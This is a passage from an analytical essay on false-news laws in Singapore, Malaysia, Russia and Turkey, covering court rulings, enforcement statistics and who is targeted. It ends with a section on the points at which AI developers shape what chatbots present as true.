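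The Online Citizen's own case shows how much the starting point matters. In January 2020 the site reported a Malaysian group's allegation that Singapore prison officers had orders to break a prisoner's neck by kicking it if the rope snapped during a hanging. The group cited an unnamed former officer. The site attributed the claim to the group and asked the home affairs ministry for comment, but the minister ordered a correction anyway. The Court of Appeal held that reporting someone else's claim neutrally was no defence, and upheld the order partly because the site had offered no evidence that the claim was true. The allegation may well have been baseless, but if it had been true, the proof would have been inside the prison, just as the State Department held the papers Cooper needed.

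The court's rule on meaning also favours ministers. If a text has several reasonable meanings, a minister may act on a false one, as long as an appreciable part of the audience would read it that way. The SDP had written about a rising *proportion* of layoffs, which the minister read as a claim that the number was rising. A proportion can rise while the number falls. If a country lays off 100 of 10,000 managers in one year and 90 of 6,000 in the next, the share goes from 1% to 1.5%. Ang Cheng Hock rejected the minister's reading because it ignored the word "proportion", but dismissed the party's case on another reading. The Court of Appeal accepted the minister's reading because some readers would have understood the sentence that way, and upheld the correction. The party won only on its chart. The minister had taken "local" to include permanent residents, but the court found that readers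 would take it to mean citizens, so it cancelled that part of the order.

The court added that a correction direction does not restrict free speech, since the speaker can leave the statement up and say publicly that the order is wrong. The Online Citizen had argued that the order forced it to defame itself. Even if the court is right about the notice, repeated orders have further consequences under the Act. A website that carries three falsehoods within six months can become a "declared online location", which must display a warning and may not earn money.

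### The record to July 2026

The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) gives the official totals for 92 cases, some of which led to several orders.

| Measure | What it requires | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The speaker adds a notice | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | A platform adds a notice to the material | 39 |
| General correction direction | A platform, newspaper or broadcaster carries a notice to its whole audience | 5 |
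| Stop-communication direction | The speaker takes the statement down | 0 |
| Disabling direction | A platform blocks the material in Singapore | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet providers block a site, for example after it ignores an order | 5 |
| Access disabling order | A platform blocks a declared online location that breaks its conditions | 3 |
| Declared online locations | The site or page carries a warning and loses its income | 27 |

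No minister has ordered a speaker to take a statement down, which supports the government's argument that it adds facts and leaves readers to decide. But the eight blocking and disabling orders cut off access. In January 2025 the government blocked East Asia Forum's website after claiming it had failed to comply, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Singapore 2025*. The government lifted one blocking order in June 2026.

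Few recipients challenge the orders. By November 2021 they had made 12 applications to ministers, equal to about 15% of all directions, according to the communications ministry's answer to Parliament (MCI, 2021). Ministers accepted two, both because the recipients could not comply for technical reasons. Five of the other ten recipients appealed to the High Court. One withdrew, two cases were pending, and the other two were the SDP and Online Citizen cases that went to the Court of Appeal. The High Court dismissed another SDP challenge in 2022, and the party then asked for permission to appeal, according to Legal Wires. In September 2023, ministers cancelled one correction direction, one targeted correction direction and one blocking order.

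Many of the orders are probably accurate, but the low rate of challenge, which governments could cite as a sign of accuracy, is weaker evidence than it looks. Recipients have to post the notice within about a day, their first application goes to a minister who has already decided, and winning two years later gains them little beyond the removal of an old notice.

### Who receives the orders

The first four uses of the Act, in late 2019, were against two opposition politicians, the SDP, and Alex Tan, a dissident blogger in Australia. When members of parliament asked about partisan bias, S. Iswaran, the communications minister, called the pattern an "unfortunate convergence or coincidence" and said that if the people involved were politically affiliated, "that's just the consequence of their actions", according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore defends fake news law, saying it’s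 a ‘coincidence’ that politicians targeted*.

The pattern continued after those four cases. The International Commission of Jurists counted 83 uses in the first two years and concluded that most had targeted opposition politicians, government critics and independent media. It based that conclusion on a university study from January 2021, which could not have covered the last nine months of that period. Goh's count for the *Straits Times* runs to June 2024 and includes 163 orders of all kinds. Tan and the pages he managed received 27, The Online Citizen and its successor site 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, who leads the small opposition Reform Party, 12. Those three account for more than a third of the total.

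The topics were more varied. COVID-19 was the subject of 44 orders, including one against a false report that the virus had closed a train station. Another 11 were about a 2023 controversy over ministers' homes on Ridout Road, and 10 were about claims regarding a population of ten million, which were prominent in the 2020 election.

During election campaigns, the power passes from ministers to their permanent secretaries, the senior civil servants in each ministry. In 2020 these officials issued 20 correction directions in the less than three weeks between the formal start of the election and polling day, out of 65 orders of all kinds that year. Some increase is expected because campaigns produce more political claims. Five days before the vote, a university society and three news outlets received orders over remarks by Paul Tambyah, an opposition politician and infectious diseases specialist,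 about how the manpower ministry had handled COVID-19 in migrant workers' dormitories. The International Commission of Jurists considered it unclear whether the remarks were fact or opinion. Around the 2025 election, CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civil liberties for an international alliance of campaign groups, recorded correction directions to a YouTube channel and an opposition politician.

Carol Soon, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, gave Goh a different explanation from Iswaran's. She noted that false statements appear in many places online, but the government generally acts against prominent politicians and activists, which she attributed to their influence on public opinion. Correcting the falsehoods that most people will see is a reasonable policy, but it involves choosing whom to correct, so if Soon is right, the pattern is not a coincidence.

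The government has also explained a decision not to order corrections. In January 2026 YouTube accounts were publishing many AI-generated videos with invented stories about Singapore, including one that called Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's resignation "a foregone conclusion". A member of parliament asked why no minister had issued a correction direction. MDDI (2026) replied that Singaporeans would see that the stories were made up, that news outlets had reported the government's statement on them, and that YouTube had removed most of the videos under its own rules. These are sensible reasons to think a notice would add little, but they also mean that the most blatant fabrications can go without a notice while an arguable sentence in a news article gets one. Eugene Tan, a law professor, told Goh that some people may come to assume a statement is probably not false if ministers have not corrected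 it.

### Thirty labels against three

In a hypothetical example, the government's supporters and the opposition each publish 400 factual statements in a year, and 100 on each side are false. An authority correctly labels as false 30 of the opposition's statements and 3 of the government side's.

Of each side's statements, 25% were false, but a reader who judges the sides by their labels will think the figure was 7.5% for the opposition and 0.75% for the government side. A reader who also treats every unlabelled statement as true will end up believing 97 false statements from the government side and only 70 from the opposition. Among the unlabelled statements, 24% of the government side's are false, compared with 19% of the opposition's. Even perfectly accurate labels can therefore mislead readers in favour of the side that receives fewer of them.

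Appeals would not correct this. All 30 opposition speakers would lose in court, because their statements were false and POFMA does not allow appeals on the ground of unequal treatment. The authority could truthfully say that no court had ever found one of its labels wrong.

The split doesn't prove bias either. If the authority had picked 33 of the 200 false statements at random, the chance of taking three or fewer from the government side would be less than one in a million. But an honest authority might consider only statements that reached a wide audience. If 60 of the opposition's false statements did so and only 6 of the government side's, labelling half of each group would also produce 30 and 3. To distinguish bias from a difference in reach, someone independent would have to collect false statements from both sides, including unlabelled ones, and compare how the authority treated those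 with similar reach. The counts of Singapore's orders cover only labelled statements, so they show that critics of the government receive a large share of the orders, but not what share of either side's falsehoods ministers leave alone.

### The Online Citizen and its inferences

The Online Citizen received two correction directions in one week of March 2026. On 23 March the law minister, Edwin Tong, ordered Terry Xu and the site's publisher to correct an article about the appointment of the attorney general, according to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026). The notices had to appear on the site, on its social media pages and in the *Straits Times*. No minister had previously used the power to order a notice in print. The quarter-page notice cost the publisher S$10,400, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Singapore* (2026). That is more than half the maximum fine for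 an individual who ignores an order.

The government justified the print notice by citing the site's record. In a joint statement with the law ministry, MDDI (2026) counted 24 correction directions against the site and its affiliated pages in six years. Recipients had challenged three in court without success and had not disputed 20 others. The ministries argued that falsehoods also spread offline to people who never see the original post, so a newspaper correction can reach people an online notice would miss.

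Declassified UK, a British news site, reported that Israeli military data included two holders of Singapore passports. Shanmugam, by then the home affairs minister, told Parliament on 5 March that his ministry had "no substantiated information" that any Singaporean had served in the Israeli forces, and that Israel had not replied to a request for information. The Online Citizen published an analysis the same day calling his answer "careful, precise, and notably incomplete". On 26 March Shanmugam ordered a correction. The order listed six statements as false, including that he had deliberately given incomplete answers, that the government could identify the two people but had chosen not to, and that it had held back to protect relations with Israel.

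The Online Citizen published the notices along with a rebuttal, *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026). The site argued that it had never claimed inside knowledge. It said it had drawn inferences from the minister's public words and from how the government usually enforces the law, and that the order had rewritten those inferences as claims about secret motives. It also quoted Shanmugam's 2019 assurance to Parliament that views based on accurate facts were "not within this Bill".

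Whether a minister deliberately left something out is a question of fact, even though outsiders can only infer the answer. Under the Court of Appeal's ruling, a court would ask whether an appreciable part of the audience would read the article as making the claim, and whether a reasonable person would take the claim as a statement of fact. It would not be enough for the site to show that it had meant to offer analysis. An English court allowed more room for inference when it read Simon Singh's "not a jot of evidence" as a value judgement.

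One of The Online Citizen's arguments is weak. The government had said that it issued no order against Declassified UK because it could not verify the report. The Online Citizen had suggested that the government held back because the report was true, and thought it inconsistent for the government to then label that suggestion false. But the government can know why it held back without knowing whether two Singaporeans served in Israel. However, nobody outside the government can check the reason it gives. In this case, the minister knew their own intentions best and also decided that the article was false.

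On 30 June the ministry announced that two more websites would become declared online locations, according to CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026). The ministry described them as The Online Citizen's alternate address and a second site called Heidoh, and accused both of persistently communicating falsehoods.

### Two prosecutions

In 2026 prosecutors also brought criminal charges under the Act, including one over a refusal to publish a notice. In October 2024 the activist Kokila Annamalai posted on Facebook and X about a prisoner on death row. The government read her posts as claiming that it schedules and stays executions arbitrarily and that the state does not have to prove a drug trafficking charge. The POFMA Office's *Woman to be charged with an offence* (2026) alleges that she received a correction direction on 5 October and did not comply.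 Prosecutors charged her on 23 April 2026.

Annamalai had explained her refusal to comply in an article titled "I Defy". In October 2026 she contested the charge in what CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) called the first such trial. The offence is failing to comply with an order without a reasonable excuse. As the Act is worded, the prosecution has to prove that she received the order and disobeyed it, not that her posts were false. A speaker who wants a court to rule on whether a post is false has to obey the order first and then appeal.

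In the other case, a criminal court does have to consider whether statements were false. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, a critic of the government, with three counts of communicating false statements in TikTok videos, two counts of defamation and one of promoting ill will between racial groups. Rajoo had received correction directions in 2023 and 2025, and a police warning in between. Each false-statement charge carries up to five years in prison and a S$50,000 fine. Prosecutors must show that the speaker knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and likely to cause one of the harms the Act lists. This is a heavier burden than a minister must meet to issue a correction direction, but the listed harms again include a loss of public confidence in the government.

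### What corrections do to readers and speakers

There is little evidence on whether the notices work. Soon surveyed about 2,000 people on their media use during the 2020 election. Only 39% were confident that regulations like POFMA had reduced false information online, 20% disagreed, and 41% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey measured opinions about the law and did not test whether the notices changed anyone's mind. Alton Chua, a professor of communication and information, told Goh that placing a government statement beside an article assumes readers will weigh the two rationally, but deep-seated beliefs do not change so easily.

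Speed matters too, since a notice does little for people who have already read the post. Goh found that the most common gap between a post and an order was one day, which fits the government's case for letting ministers act before a court does. But the average was 6.25 days, and one pair of orders about COVID-19 vaccines came 40 days after the posts, which might have been enough time for a court hearing.

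Self-censorship is harder to measure, because people rarely say what they have decided not to publish. In its *World Report 2025*, Human Rights Watch accuses the government of using the Act to intimidate people into censoring themselves. Chua credited the government with calibrated use of the Act, but said it was hard to tell whether ministers had spared academics or academics had started to censor themselves.

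Opposition politicians responded to orders in different ways. Jeyaretnam complied with every order, declared his five platforms as the Act required, and kept posting. The SDP complied, publicly disagreed, and went to court. Leong Mun Wai of the Progress Singapore Party took down his post, although a correction direction does not require that, and resigned as his party's secretary-general in February 2024 to "take responsibility" for the order.

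## Malaysia, Russia and Turkey: false news as a crime

Malaysia went further than Singapore and made false news a crime punishable by up to six years in prison. Its Anti-Fake News Act took effect on 11 April 2018, four weeks before a general election. During the campaign, the police investigated the opposition leader under the Act, but he won the election and took office. Power has changed hands several times since, so Malaysia's record shows what governments do with such a law when they inherit it from their opponents.

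### The Anti-Fake News Act 2018

Barisan Nasional, the coalition that introduced the Act, had governed Malaysia since independence in 1957. Its leader, Najib Razak, faced a corruption scandal over the state investment fund 1MDB, and his government had classified the auditor-general's report on the fund as secret. The government introduced the bill on 26 March 2018, the lower house passed it on 2 April after a two-day debate, and the Senate passed it the next day, according to Kok's *Suppressing Fake News or Chilling Free Speech*. Firstpost's *Malaysia approves six years' imprisonment for fake news* reports that the first draft proposed up to ten years in prison.

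Malaysia's *Anti-Fake News Act 2018* defined fake news to include any news, information, data or reports that were "wholly or partly false". Anyone who "maliciously" created, published or circulated it faced a fine of up to RM500,000 (about US$127,000 at the time), up to six years in prison, or both. The offence applied to people of any nationality, anywhere in the world, if the news concerned Malaysia or affected a Malaysian citizen.

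The Malaysian Bar Council warned that, because of the word "partly", journalists would have to be completely correct or be accused of being partially false, as Fernandez (2019) reports in *Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act*. The Act gave eight examples of the offence. In one, a person commits it by posting that a food product contains harmful ingredients, when the product did once contain them but is no longer on sale.

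On paper, speakers in Malaysia had two protections that recipients of Singapore's correction directions lack. A criminal court decided whether a statement was false, and the prosecution had to prove malice. One of the law's illustrations spared someone who passed on a falsehood without knowing it was false. But a person affected by a publication could also ask the court to order its removal without the publisher present. The publisher then had fourteen days to challenge the order and had to obey it in the meantime. If the government had obtained the order on grounds of public order or national security, the publisher could not challenge it.

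Najib presented the Act as protection against security threats, and the minister Azalina Othman Said denied that it had anything to do with the election, according to theSun's *PM*. Disinformation was also a concern outside Malaysia. *Anti-fake news laws could be the only way to counter disinformation*, a column in The National defending the Act, pointed out that a European commissioner had just warned that disinformation could subvert democratic systems.

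### A tourist's video and a candidate's plane

On 21 April 2018, ten days after the Act took effect, gunmen in Kuala Lumpur killed Fadi al-Batsh, a Palestinian engineer affiliated with Hamas. Salah Salem Saleh Sulaiman, a Danish citizen visiting the country, posted a YouTube video in which he said he had been with al-Batsh and accused the police of taking 50 minutes to respond, while the police said they had taken eight minutes.

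On 30 April Sulaiman pleaded guilty without a lawyer. The judge sentenced him to a week in prison and fined him RM10,000, with a month in jail if he did not pay, according to Malaysiakini's *Danish man first in country to plead guilty to fake news charge*. He went to jail for the month (Wahari, 2018, *Foreign Visitor Sentenced to Jail in Malaysia's First 'Fake News' Conviction*).

The figure of eight minutes came from the police, whom Sulaiman had criticised. Because he pleaded guilty, the court never tested that figure or had to decide whether a witness who misjudges the time after a shooting is malicious. How long the police took is a question of fact, which should be the easiest kind of case for a false-news law.

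Two days later the police announced an investigation of Mahathir Mohamad, who was leading the opposition coalition, Pakatan Harapan, at 92. He had been prime minister for 22 years, until 2003. He had said that someone sabotaged the plane he chartered to go and register as a candidate. The aviation authority found no sign of sabotage, and its chairman condemned "wild and false" claims made for political gain, according to The Jakarta Post's *Malaysia's opposition leader Mahathir under investigation for fake news* (2018). Fernandez notes that the police acted on a complaint that reportedly came from Najib's supporters.

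The police also investigated Rafizi Ramli, another opposition leader, for saying that an opposition candidate had been unable to file his nomination papers, according to DW's *Malaysian opposition snared in 'fake news' law* (2018). In a third case, they investigated Wong Tack, an opposition candidate who had argued that a rival from the governing coalition was not eligible to stand. A member of another party in that coalition filed the complaint against Wong, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Pakatan's Bentong candidate investigated under Anti-Fake News Act*.

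The Act gave no minister the job of choosing cases, but in practice a political rival could file a complaint and the police, who answered to the government, could act on it. Even the threat of a complaint was useful. Fernandez describes a candidate, already a senator, who appeared in an opposition video handing out packets believed to contain cash. The senator did not deny distributing them. She said she was using her senator's allocation to help the poor, and that this kind of video was why the Act had been approved.

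Defenders of the Act can reply that it did little of the harm its critics had predicted. Prosecutors charged no opposition politician under it, and no Malaysian critic of the government went to prison. It did not silence the campaign either, since the opposition won the election while it was in force. But the one person imprisoned under the Act had criticised the police, and it had been in force for only 28 days when the government fell. The investigations of opposition leaders ended without charges because those leaders won, not because a court had cleared them. Nobody can know what prosecutors would have done if Najib had stayed in office.

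### The suspect becomes prime minister

Pakatan Harapan had promised to repeal the Act. But four days after the election, Mahathir said on television that he would keep it and give fake news "a clear definition", according to AP's *Malaysia's new leader indicates anti-fake news law to stay*. He also said the government would not censor newspapers "as long as their reports are based on the truth", according to The Malaysian Insight's *Anti-fake news law to stay, says Dr Mahathir*. Less than two weeks earlier, the police had been investigating whether his statement about the plane was true.

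His ally Lim Guan Eng said the next day that the coalition's position was still to abolish the Act, which he believed Najib's government had designed to cover up the 1MDB scandal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *PH still committed to axing fake news law, says Guan Eng* (2018). In 1998, during Mahathir's first period in office, Lim had gone to prison partly for publishing false news in a pamphlet, an offence under the Printing Presses and Publications Act 1984. The 1984 Act puts a heavier burden of proof on the accused than the 2018 Act does. Kok explains that it presumes malice unless the accused shows that he took reasonable steps to check the news.

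Before his appointment, the new attorney general, Tommy Thomas, had called the Act "a disgraceful piece of legislation" that no amendment could improve. In office, he said he would have to respect the law if the police brought a case under it, because it had not been repealed.

The lower house voted for repeal on 16 August 2018. On 12 September the Senate rejected the repeal bill by 28 votes to 21, with three abstentions. The Senate had never rejected a bill before, according to Malay Mail (2018). Barisan Nasional still held 33 of the 68 Senate seats, against 19 for Pakatan Harapan. Khairul Azwan Harun, a Barisan Nasional senator, argued that parliament should improve the law instead of abolishing it, because misinformation was a real threat and had targeted the new prime minister that week.

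The vote left the Act in the hands of Barisan Nasional's opponents. Khairudin Samad, the president of the senators' council, had warned that the new government could use the Act against Barisan Nasional, according to theSun's *Bid to axe fake news law rejected*. Unlike the American Federalists, who gave their Sedition Act an expiry date, Barisan Nasional had set none, perhaps because it had never lost a general election.

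The constitution allowed the Senate to delay the repeal by a year but not to stop it. In October 2019, as the second attempt at repeal approached, Mahathir again hinted that he might amend the Act instead. The lower house passed the repeal six days later, and the Senate approved it on 19 December. The king assented on 20 January 2020. The *Anti-Fake News (Repeal) Act 2020* still allowed pending investigations and prosecutions to continue as if the old law were in force.

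Pakatan Harapan therefore kept its promise, and it obtained no convictions under the Act before repealing it. The politicians the law had been used against could now use it themselves, and they chose not to. But they took twenty months to repeal it, and for some of that time the prime minister was unsure that he wanted to.

### The emergency ordinance of 2021

Mahathir's coalition collapsed early in 2020, and Muhyiddin Yassin formed a government with parties that had lost the election. In January 2021 the king declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, and parliament stopped sitting. On 11 March the government issued a fake news ordinance, which needed no vote in parliament. *Malaysia* (2021), an analysis by the international free-expression group ARTICLE 19, found that the government had copied broad sections of the ordinance word for word from the 2018 Act.

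The new offence covered a narrower subject, only news about the pandemic or the emergency, and its maximum prison term was three years. But it was wider in other ways, since prosecutors no longer had to prove malice. It was enough that the news was partly false and likely to cause "fear or alarm". The ordinance also set aside some of the ordinary rules of evidence, allowed arrests without a warrant, and let the authorities order people to decrypt their data.

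By June 2021 the police had opened at least 21 investigations, and prosecutors had charged at least two people, a housewife and a tutor, with spreading false news about COVID-19 and vaccination. In May, Ti Lian Ker, a deputy minister who had voted as a senator in 2018 to keep the Anti-Fake News Act, deleted a tweet after people accused him of spreading a conspiracy theory about the virus. He said he had only been questioning an article. That explanation might have been a defence if the law had required malice, but under the ordinance a prosecutor needed to show only that a false post was likely to cause alarm.

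The ordinance ceased to have effect after the emergency ended in August 2021. The government had been able to restore most of the repealed offence in one step because the text already existed and parliament was not sitting and could not object.

### Section 233, which every government kept

Malaysian governments had an older law to fall back on. Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 punishes online communication that is "obscene, indecent, false, menacing or offensive in character" and intended to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. Kok points out that the statement need not be false. Prosecutors can choose "offensive" instead, and then its truth doesn't matter, much as it didn't matter to judges in seditious libel cases.

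Under Najib, the authorities used section 233 against the news site Malaysiakini. The site had posted a video of a press conference in which an anti-corruption campaigner called the attorney general *haprak*, or good for nothing. The regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), ordered the site to take the item down. Malaysiakini cut the insult, but prosecutors still charged its editor, Steven Gan, and its chief executive. A court acquitted them in September 2018.

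Pakatan Harapan's election manifesto had promised to abolish the draconian provisions of the 1998 Act. Instead, a deputy minister argued that existing laws made the Anti-Fake News Act unnecessary. Between 25 and 27 January 2020, in the week after the king assented to the repeal, the authorities detained four people under section 233 over social media posts about the new coronavirus.

A month later the coalition was in opposition. By June 2020 the blogger Dian Abdullah was facing charges over two blog posts, according to Global Voices' *Malaysia's new government probes journalists, critics despite free speech pledge* (2020). The police also questioned Hannah Yeoh, a former deputy minister in Mahathir's government, over a tweet asking what had happened to the national plan to end child marriage. The South China Morning Post reported that they were investigating her for public mischief and for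 improper use of network facilities, the offence in section 233. Her own government could have repealed that section while in power. In 2021 the police used it again to investigate a Facebook user over a post that was offensive and "brought shame to the government", according to The Vibes' *12 investigation papers opened over Covid-19 fake news*.

Pakatan Harapan returned to power in November 2022 under Anwar Ibrahim, who had spent years in prison on charges widely seen as political. His government's amendment to section 233 took effect on 11 February 2025. It kept the word "false" but replaced "offensive" with "grossly offensive", which narrowed the offence, as the law firm LHAG (2026) explains. It also raised the maximum fine from RM50,000 to RM500,000, the same as under the repealed Anti-Fake News Act.

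The courts then considered the older wording in a case brought by Heidy Quah, a refugee rights activist charged over a Facebook post about conditions in an immigration detention centre. On 19 August 2025 the Court of Appeal struck out "offensive" and "annoy" as violations of free speech and equality, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Anwar's government appealed, and on 6 February 2026 the Federal Court, the country's highest court, restored both words, according to the state news agency Bernama (2026).

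The Federal Court did set some limits. It agreed that there was no basis for prosecuting Quah and held that anger at political views is not a harm the law can punish. It also said prosecutors may use the words "offensive" and "annoy" only where the speaker had an express intent to annoy. ARTICLE 19's *Freedom of expression implications of the Federal Court decision in Heidy Quah* (2026) argues that this does not solve the problem, because intent to annoy is itself vague and covers much ordinary criticism. The group also objects that the court left speech about race, religion and the monarchy exposed, and that neither the MCMC nor the police force is independent of the government.

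The ruling also affected cases about false messages, because "intent to annoy" is part of that offence too. On 31 March 2026 Abdullah Aqili Romeli, a local youth leader in Amanah, a Pakatan Harapan party, put a poster about a rise in oil prices on Threads. He later admitted he had not verified it, but said he had meant to criticise government agencies for doing nothing. In July prosecutors charged him with knowingly posting something false with intent to annoy. If the Court of Appeal's ruling had stood, they would have had to show an intent to abuse, threaten or harass.

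According to the charge sheet, someone had seen the post three hours later on the eighth floor of the MCMC's building. Aqili pleaded not guilty. In October the MCMC withdrew the charge after issuing a compound of RM25,000, a payment that settles an offence without a trial, and the court acquitted him (Ghazali, 2026, *After MCMC's RM25k fine over 'fake news', Amanah Youth leader discharged*). He belonged to a governing party, so the case is evidence that the law is not used only against the opposition. The court never ruled on whether he had known the poster was false.

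In July 2026, during a state election campaign, the MCMC also issued a charge notice to Islah Wahyudi Zainudin, an independent candidate, over an Instagram post that allegedly touched on race, religion or royalty (Malaysiakini, *MCMC issues charge notice to N Sembilan candidate*, 2026). The court date was 11 August (The Star, *Negri polls*, 2026). People also still go to prison for insulting the police. In December 2026 a man received four months for three Facebook posts (Ho, *Man jailed 4 months for insulting cops*, 2026), compared with Sulaiman's original sentence of one week in 2018.

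The MCMC also runs Sebenarnya.my, a website that has published official verdicts on rumours since 2017. The agency can therefore declare a post false, investigate its author and offer to settle the case for a fee. Lasse Schuldt's 2021 article on official fact-checking compares Malaysia's system with those of Singapore and Thailand.

Malaysia's Pakatan Harapan coalition repealed the Anti-Fake News Act, which was associated with its opponents and had been used against its own leaders. It kept section 233, which attracted less attention, and later raised the fine and defended the wording in court. No government since 1998 has repealed section 233, although several members of these governments were investigated or charged under it while in opposition.

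### Russia: the defence ministry's version

In Russia, no change of government has tested the false news law, and courts have accepted official statements as the measure of truth. On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the state media regulator, Roskomnadzor, told news outlets to rely on official Russian sources about the war. Eight days later parliament passed, and President Vladimir Putin signed, a law that added article 207.3 to the criminal code. The article punishes publicly spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, with up to fifteen years in prison if the consequences are grave.

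As written, Russia's offence resembles Malaysia's 2018 offence, since the prosecution must show that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it. In practice, if a statement contradicts the defence ministry, prosecutors treat that as proof that it was false. They treat the speaker's access to the ministry's statements as proof that the speaker knew. A defendant cannot win by producing better evidence if the court has already accepted the ministry's account.

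The opposition politician Ilya Yashin spoke on YouTube in April 2022 about the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian troops had occupied. Russia's defence ministry had said no resident suffered violence while its troops were there. On 7 December the United Nations human rights office reported that it had documented the unlawful killing of 73 civilians in Bucha. Two days later a Moscow court sentenced Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for the broadcast. He was freed in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

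OVD-Info, a Russian group that records political prosecutions, had counted more than 200 defendants under the article by early 2024. Who the law protects also depends on political favour. In March 2023 parliament extended its protection to volunteer units fighting alongside the army, including the mercenary company Wagner. Three months later Wagner mutinied, and Putin accused its leaders of treason.

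### Turkey: a crime with several conditions

Turkey's offence is more carefully drafted. In October 2022, seven months before a general election, parliament added article 217/A to the penal code, which punishes publicly spreading false information with one to three years in prison. The information must concern national security, public order or public health, the speaker must act solely to cause anxiety, fear or panic, and the act must be capable of disturbing the peace. Hiding one's identity increases the sentence by half. The main opposition party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the article, and the court refused in November 2023.

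These conditions should exclude honest mistakes, but they did not protect Sinan Aygül, a journalist in the eastern province of Bitlis. In December 2022 he tweeted an allegation that men including police officers and soldiers had sexually abused a 14-year-old girl, then withdrew the story and apologised for publishing it without checking with the authorities. A court jailed him for about a week before trial, and in February 2023 another sentenced him to ten months. His apology suggests carelessness rather than a sole intention to cause panic. It also shows that the authorities expected a reporter to check an allegation against police officers with officials first.

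Police interpreted the law's subject matter broadly after the earthquakes of February 2023, which killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. Within about a week they had detained 78 people over social media posts that they called provocative, and courts had sent 20 of them to pretrial detention. Some of these cases may not have involved article 217/A, since Turkish prosecutors can also use other speech offences. Some posts about collapsing dams and looters were false and could have endangered rescuers. Other posts criticised the slow arrival of help, which the government had a strong interest in denying.

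### How many countries, and how many journalists

Counts of false-news laws have risen quickly. Fernandez notes that, around the time of Malaysia's Act, one count found more than two dozen countries had acted against misinformation, with measures ranging from criminal penalties to teaching media literacy. Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw's 2023 survey, *Chilling Legislation*, found that 78 countries passed laws against false or misleading information on social media between 2011 and 2022.

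The second figure better shows how far such laws have spread, but it counts laws passed and doesn't measure the power that governments hold. Malaysia is counted for an Act it has repealed, while section 233, which its prosecutors still use, is left out because it dates from 1998, before the period covered. The survey ends in 2022, so it also misses later changes, such as Malaysia's tenfold increase in the fine.

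The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group in New York, counts the journalists in prison worldwide on 1 December each year. It found nine held on false-news charges in 2016, 28 in 2018 and 34 in 2020. These totals are minimums for the number of people affected, because they leave out anyone who is not a journalist, such as Sulaiman, Yashin or the Malaysian housewife, and anyone released before the count or jailed after it. Aygül, whom a Turkish court jailed in mid-December 2022 and released the same month, would not have been counted that year or the next.

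## How an AI developer decides what a model treats as true

An AI developer's staff choose training text, write instructions and pick sources, and these choices affect the model's answers even to questions that nobody at the company has thought about. The developer can therefore influence what millions of people accept as true without identifying a statement or declaring it false, whereas a minister who uses a false-news law has to do both.

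One such question is whether the American political left or right has been more violent since 2016. It is a factual question, because researchers can count attacks and deaths, but they have to choose what to count. One side could be responsible for more incidents and the other for more deaths. They also have to decide whether a smashed window at a protest counts as violence and how to classify an attacker with confused motives. Between May and July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, handled the subject in three different ways, although most of the events were years old by then.

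### Six points of control

A developer can change the answer at six points. The times below are typical, and companies differ.

| Point of control | Who acts | Time to take effect | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Data and research teams | Months, with the next new model | Very little, since most developers keep the text private |
| Fine-tuning | Research teams and their graders | Days to months | A change in the answers, but not its cause |
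| Model specification | Policy, legal, research and other staff | When training catches up | The text, if the company publishes it |
| System prompt | Any engineer with access | Minutes to hours | The text, if the company publishes it or users extract it |
| Search sources | Search and product teams | Hours to weeks | The sources cited, but not the ones left out |
| Output filters | Safety and product teams | Hours to days | A refusal, but rarely the rule behind it |

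A language model learns to predict how text continues, so its answers tend to resemble what its training text most often contains. A filter that keeps newspapers and academic journals and drops web forums may make the model better at chemistry, but it also favours journalists' and academics' accounts of political violence, whether or not anyone at the company considered that. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), an article by the American law firm ZwillGen, argues that no neutral model exists underneath such choices. It cites research in which models could name Tom Cruise's mother but often failed to name her son when given her name, because they learn such facts in one direction. What a model gets right depends partly on how people have written a fact down.

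The firm was opposing a draft federal policy against "steering" models away from accurate answers, and it is right that developers have to steer a model to make it accurate. Training a model to match published death counts, for example, improves its answers about political violence. But steering can also make answers worse, as when a developer tells a model to disregard critics of the company's owner.

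In fine-tuning, human or AI graders compare possible answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If the question is which political side is more violent, the graders' instructions could favour an answer that compares deaths, one that compares incidents, or one that declines to compare. Developers also decide how strong the evidence must be before a model states something flatly instead of admitting uncertainty. This threshold works much like the burden of proof in court, although ZwillGen treats it as an engineering trade-off. If the threshold is high, the model will answer that nobody has shown which side is more violent.

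The model specification is the developer's published document on how its models should behave. It takes effect mostly through fine-tuning, so a new rule may not change a model's behaviour for a while. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, staff from several departments approve the final text, and that text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. The specification can determine whether a model answers the violence question as a matter of fact or describes both sides of a political controversy.

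A developer can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, without retraining the model. An employee can edit one sentence and, within minutes, change every conversation that uses the prompt.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and somebody decides which sites the search covers and how to rank them. An answer about political violence will depend on whether the search returns a civil rights group's count or a conservative think tank's. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering software developers a healthcare index for its models to search, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Selected medical evidence probably serves doctors better than the open web, but whoever compiles the index decides which of the conflicting Tylenol studies a model can find. A reader can't tell from an answer's citations which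 studies the index leaves out.

Finally, separate software can check a question or a draft answer and block it. In 2024 Google restricted its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections and referred users to its search engine. A similar filter would block the violence question if it classed it as political, however the model would have answered. Such a filter favours nobody if it blocks both sides' questions alike, but few users will try both to find out.

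### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

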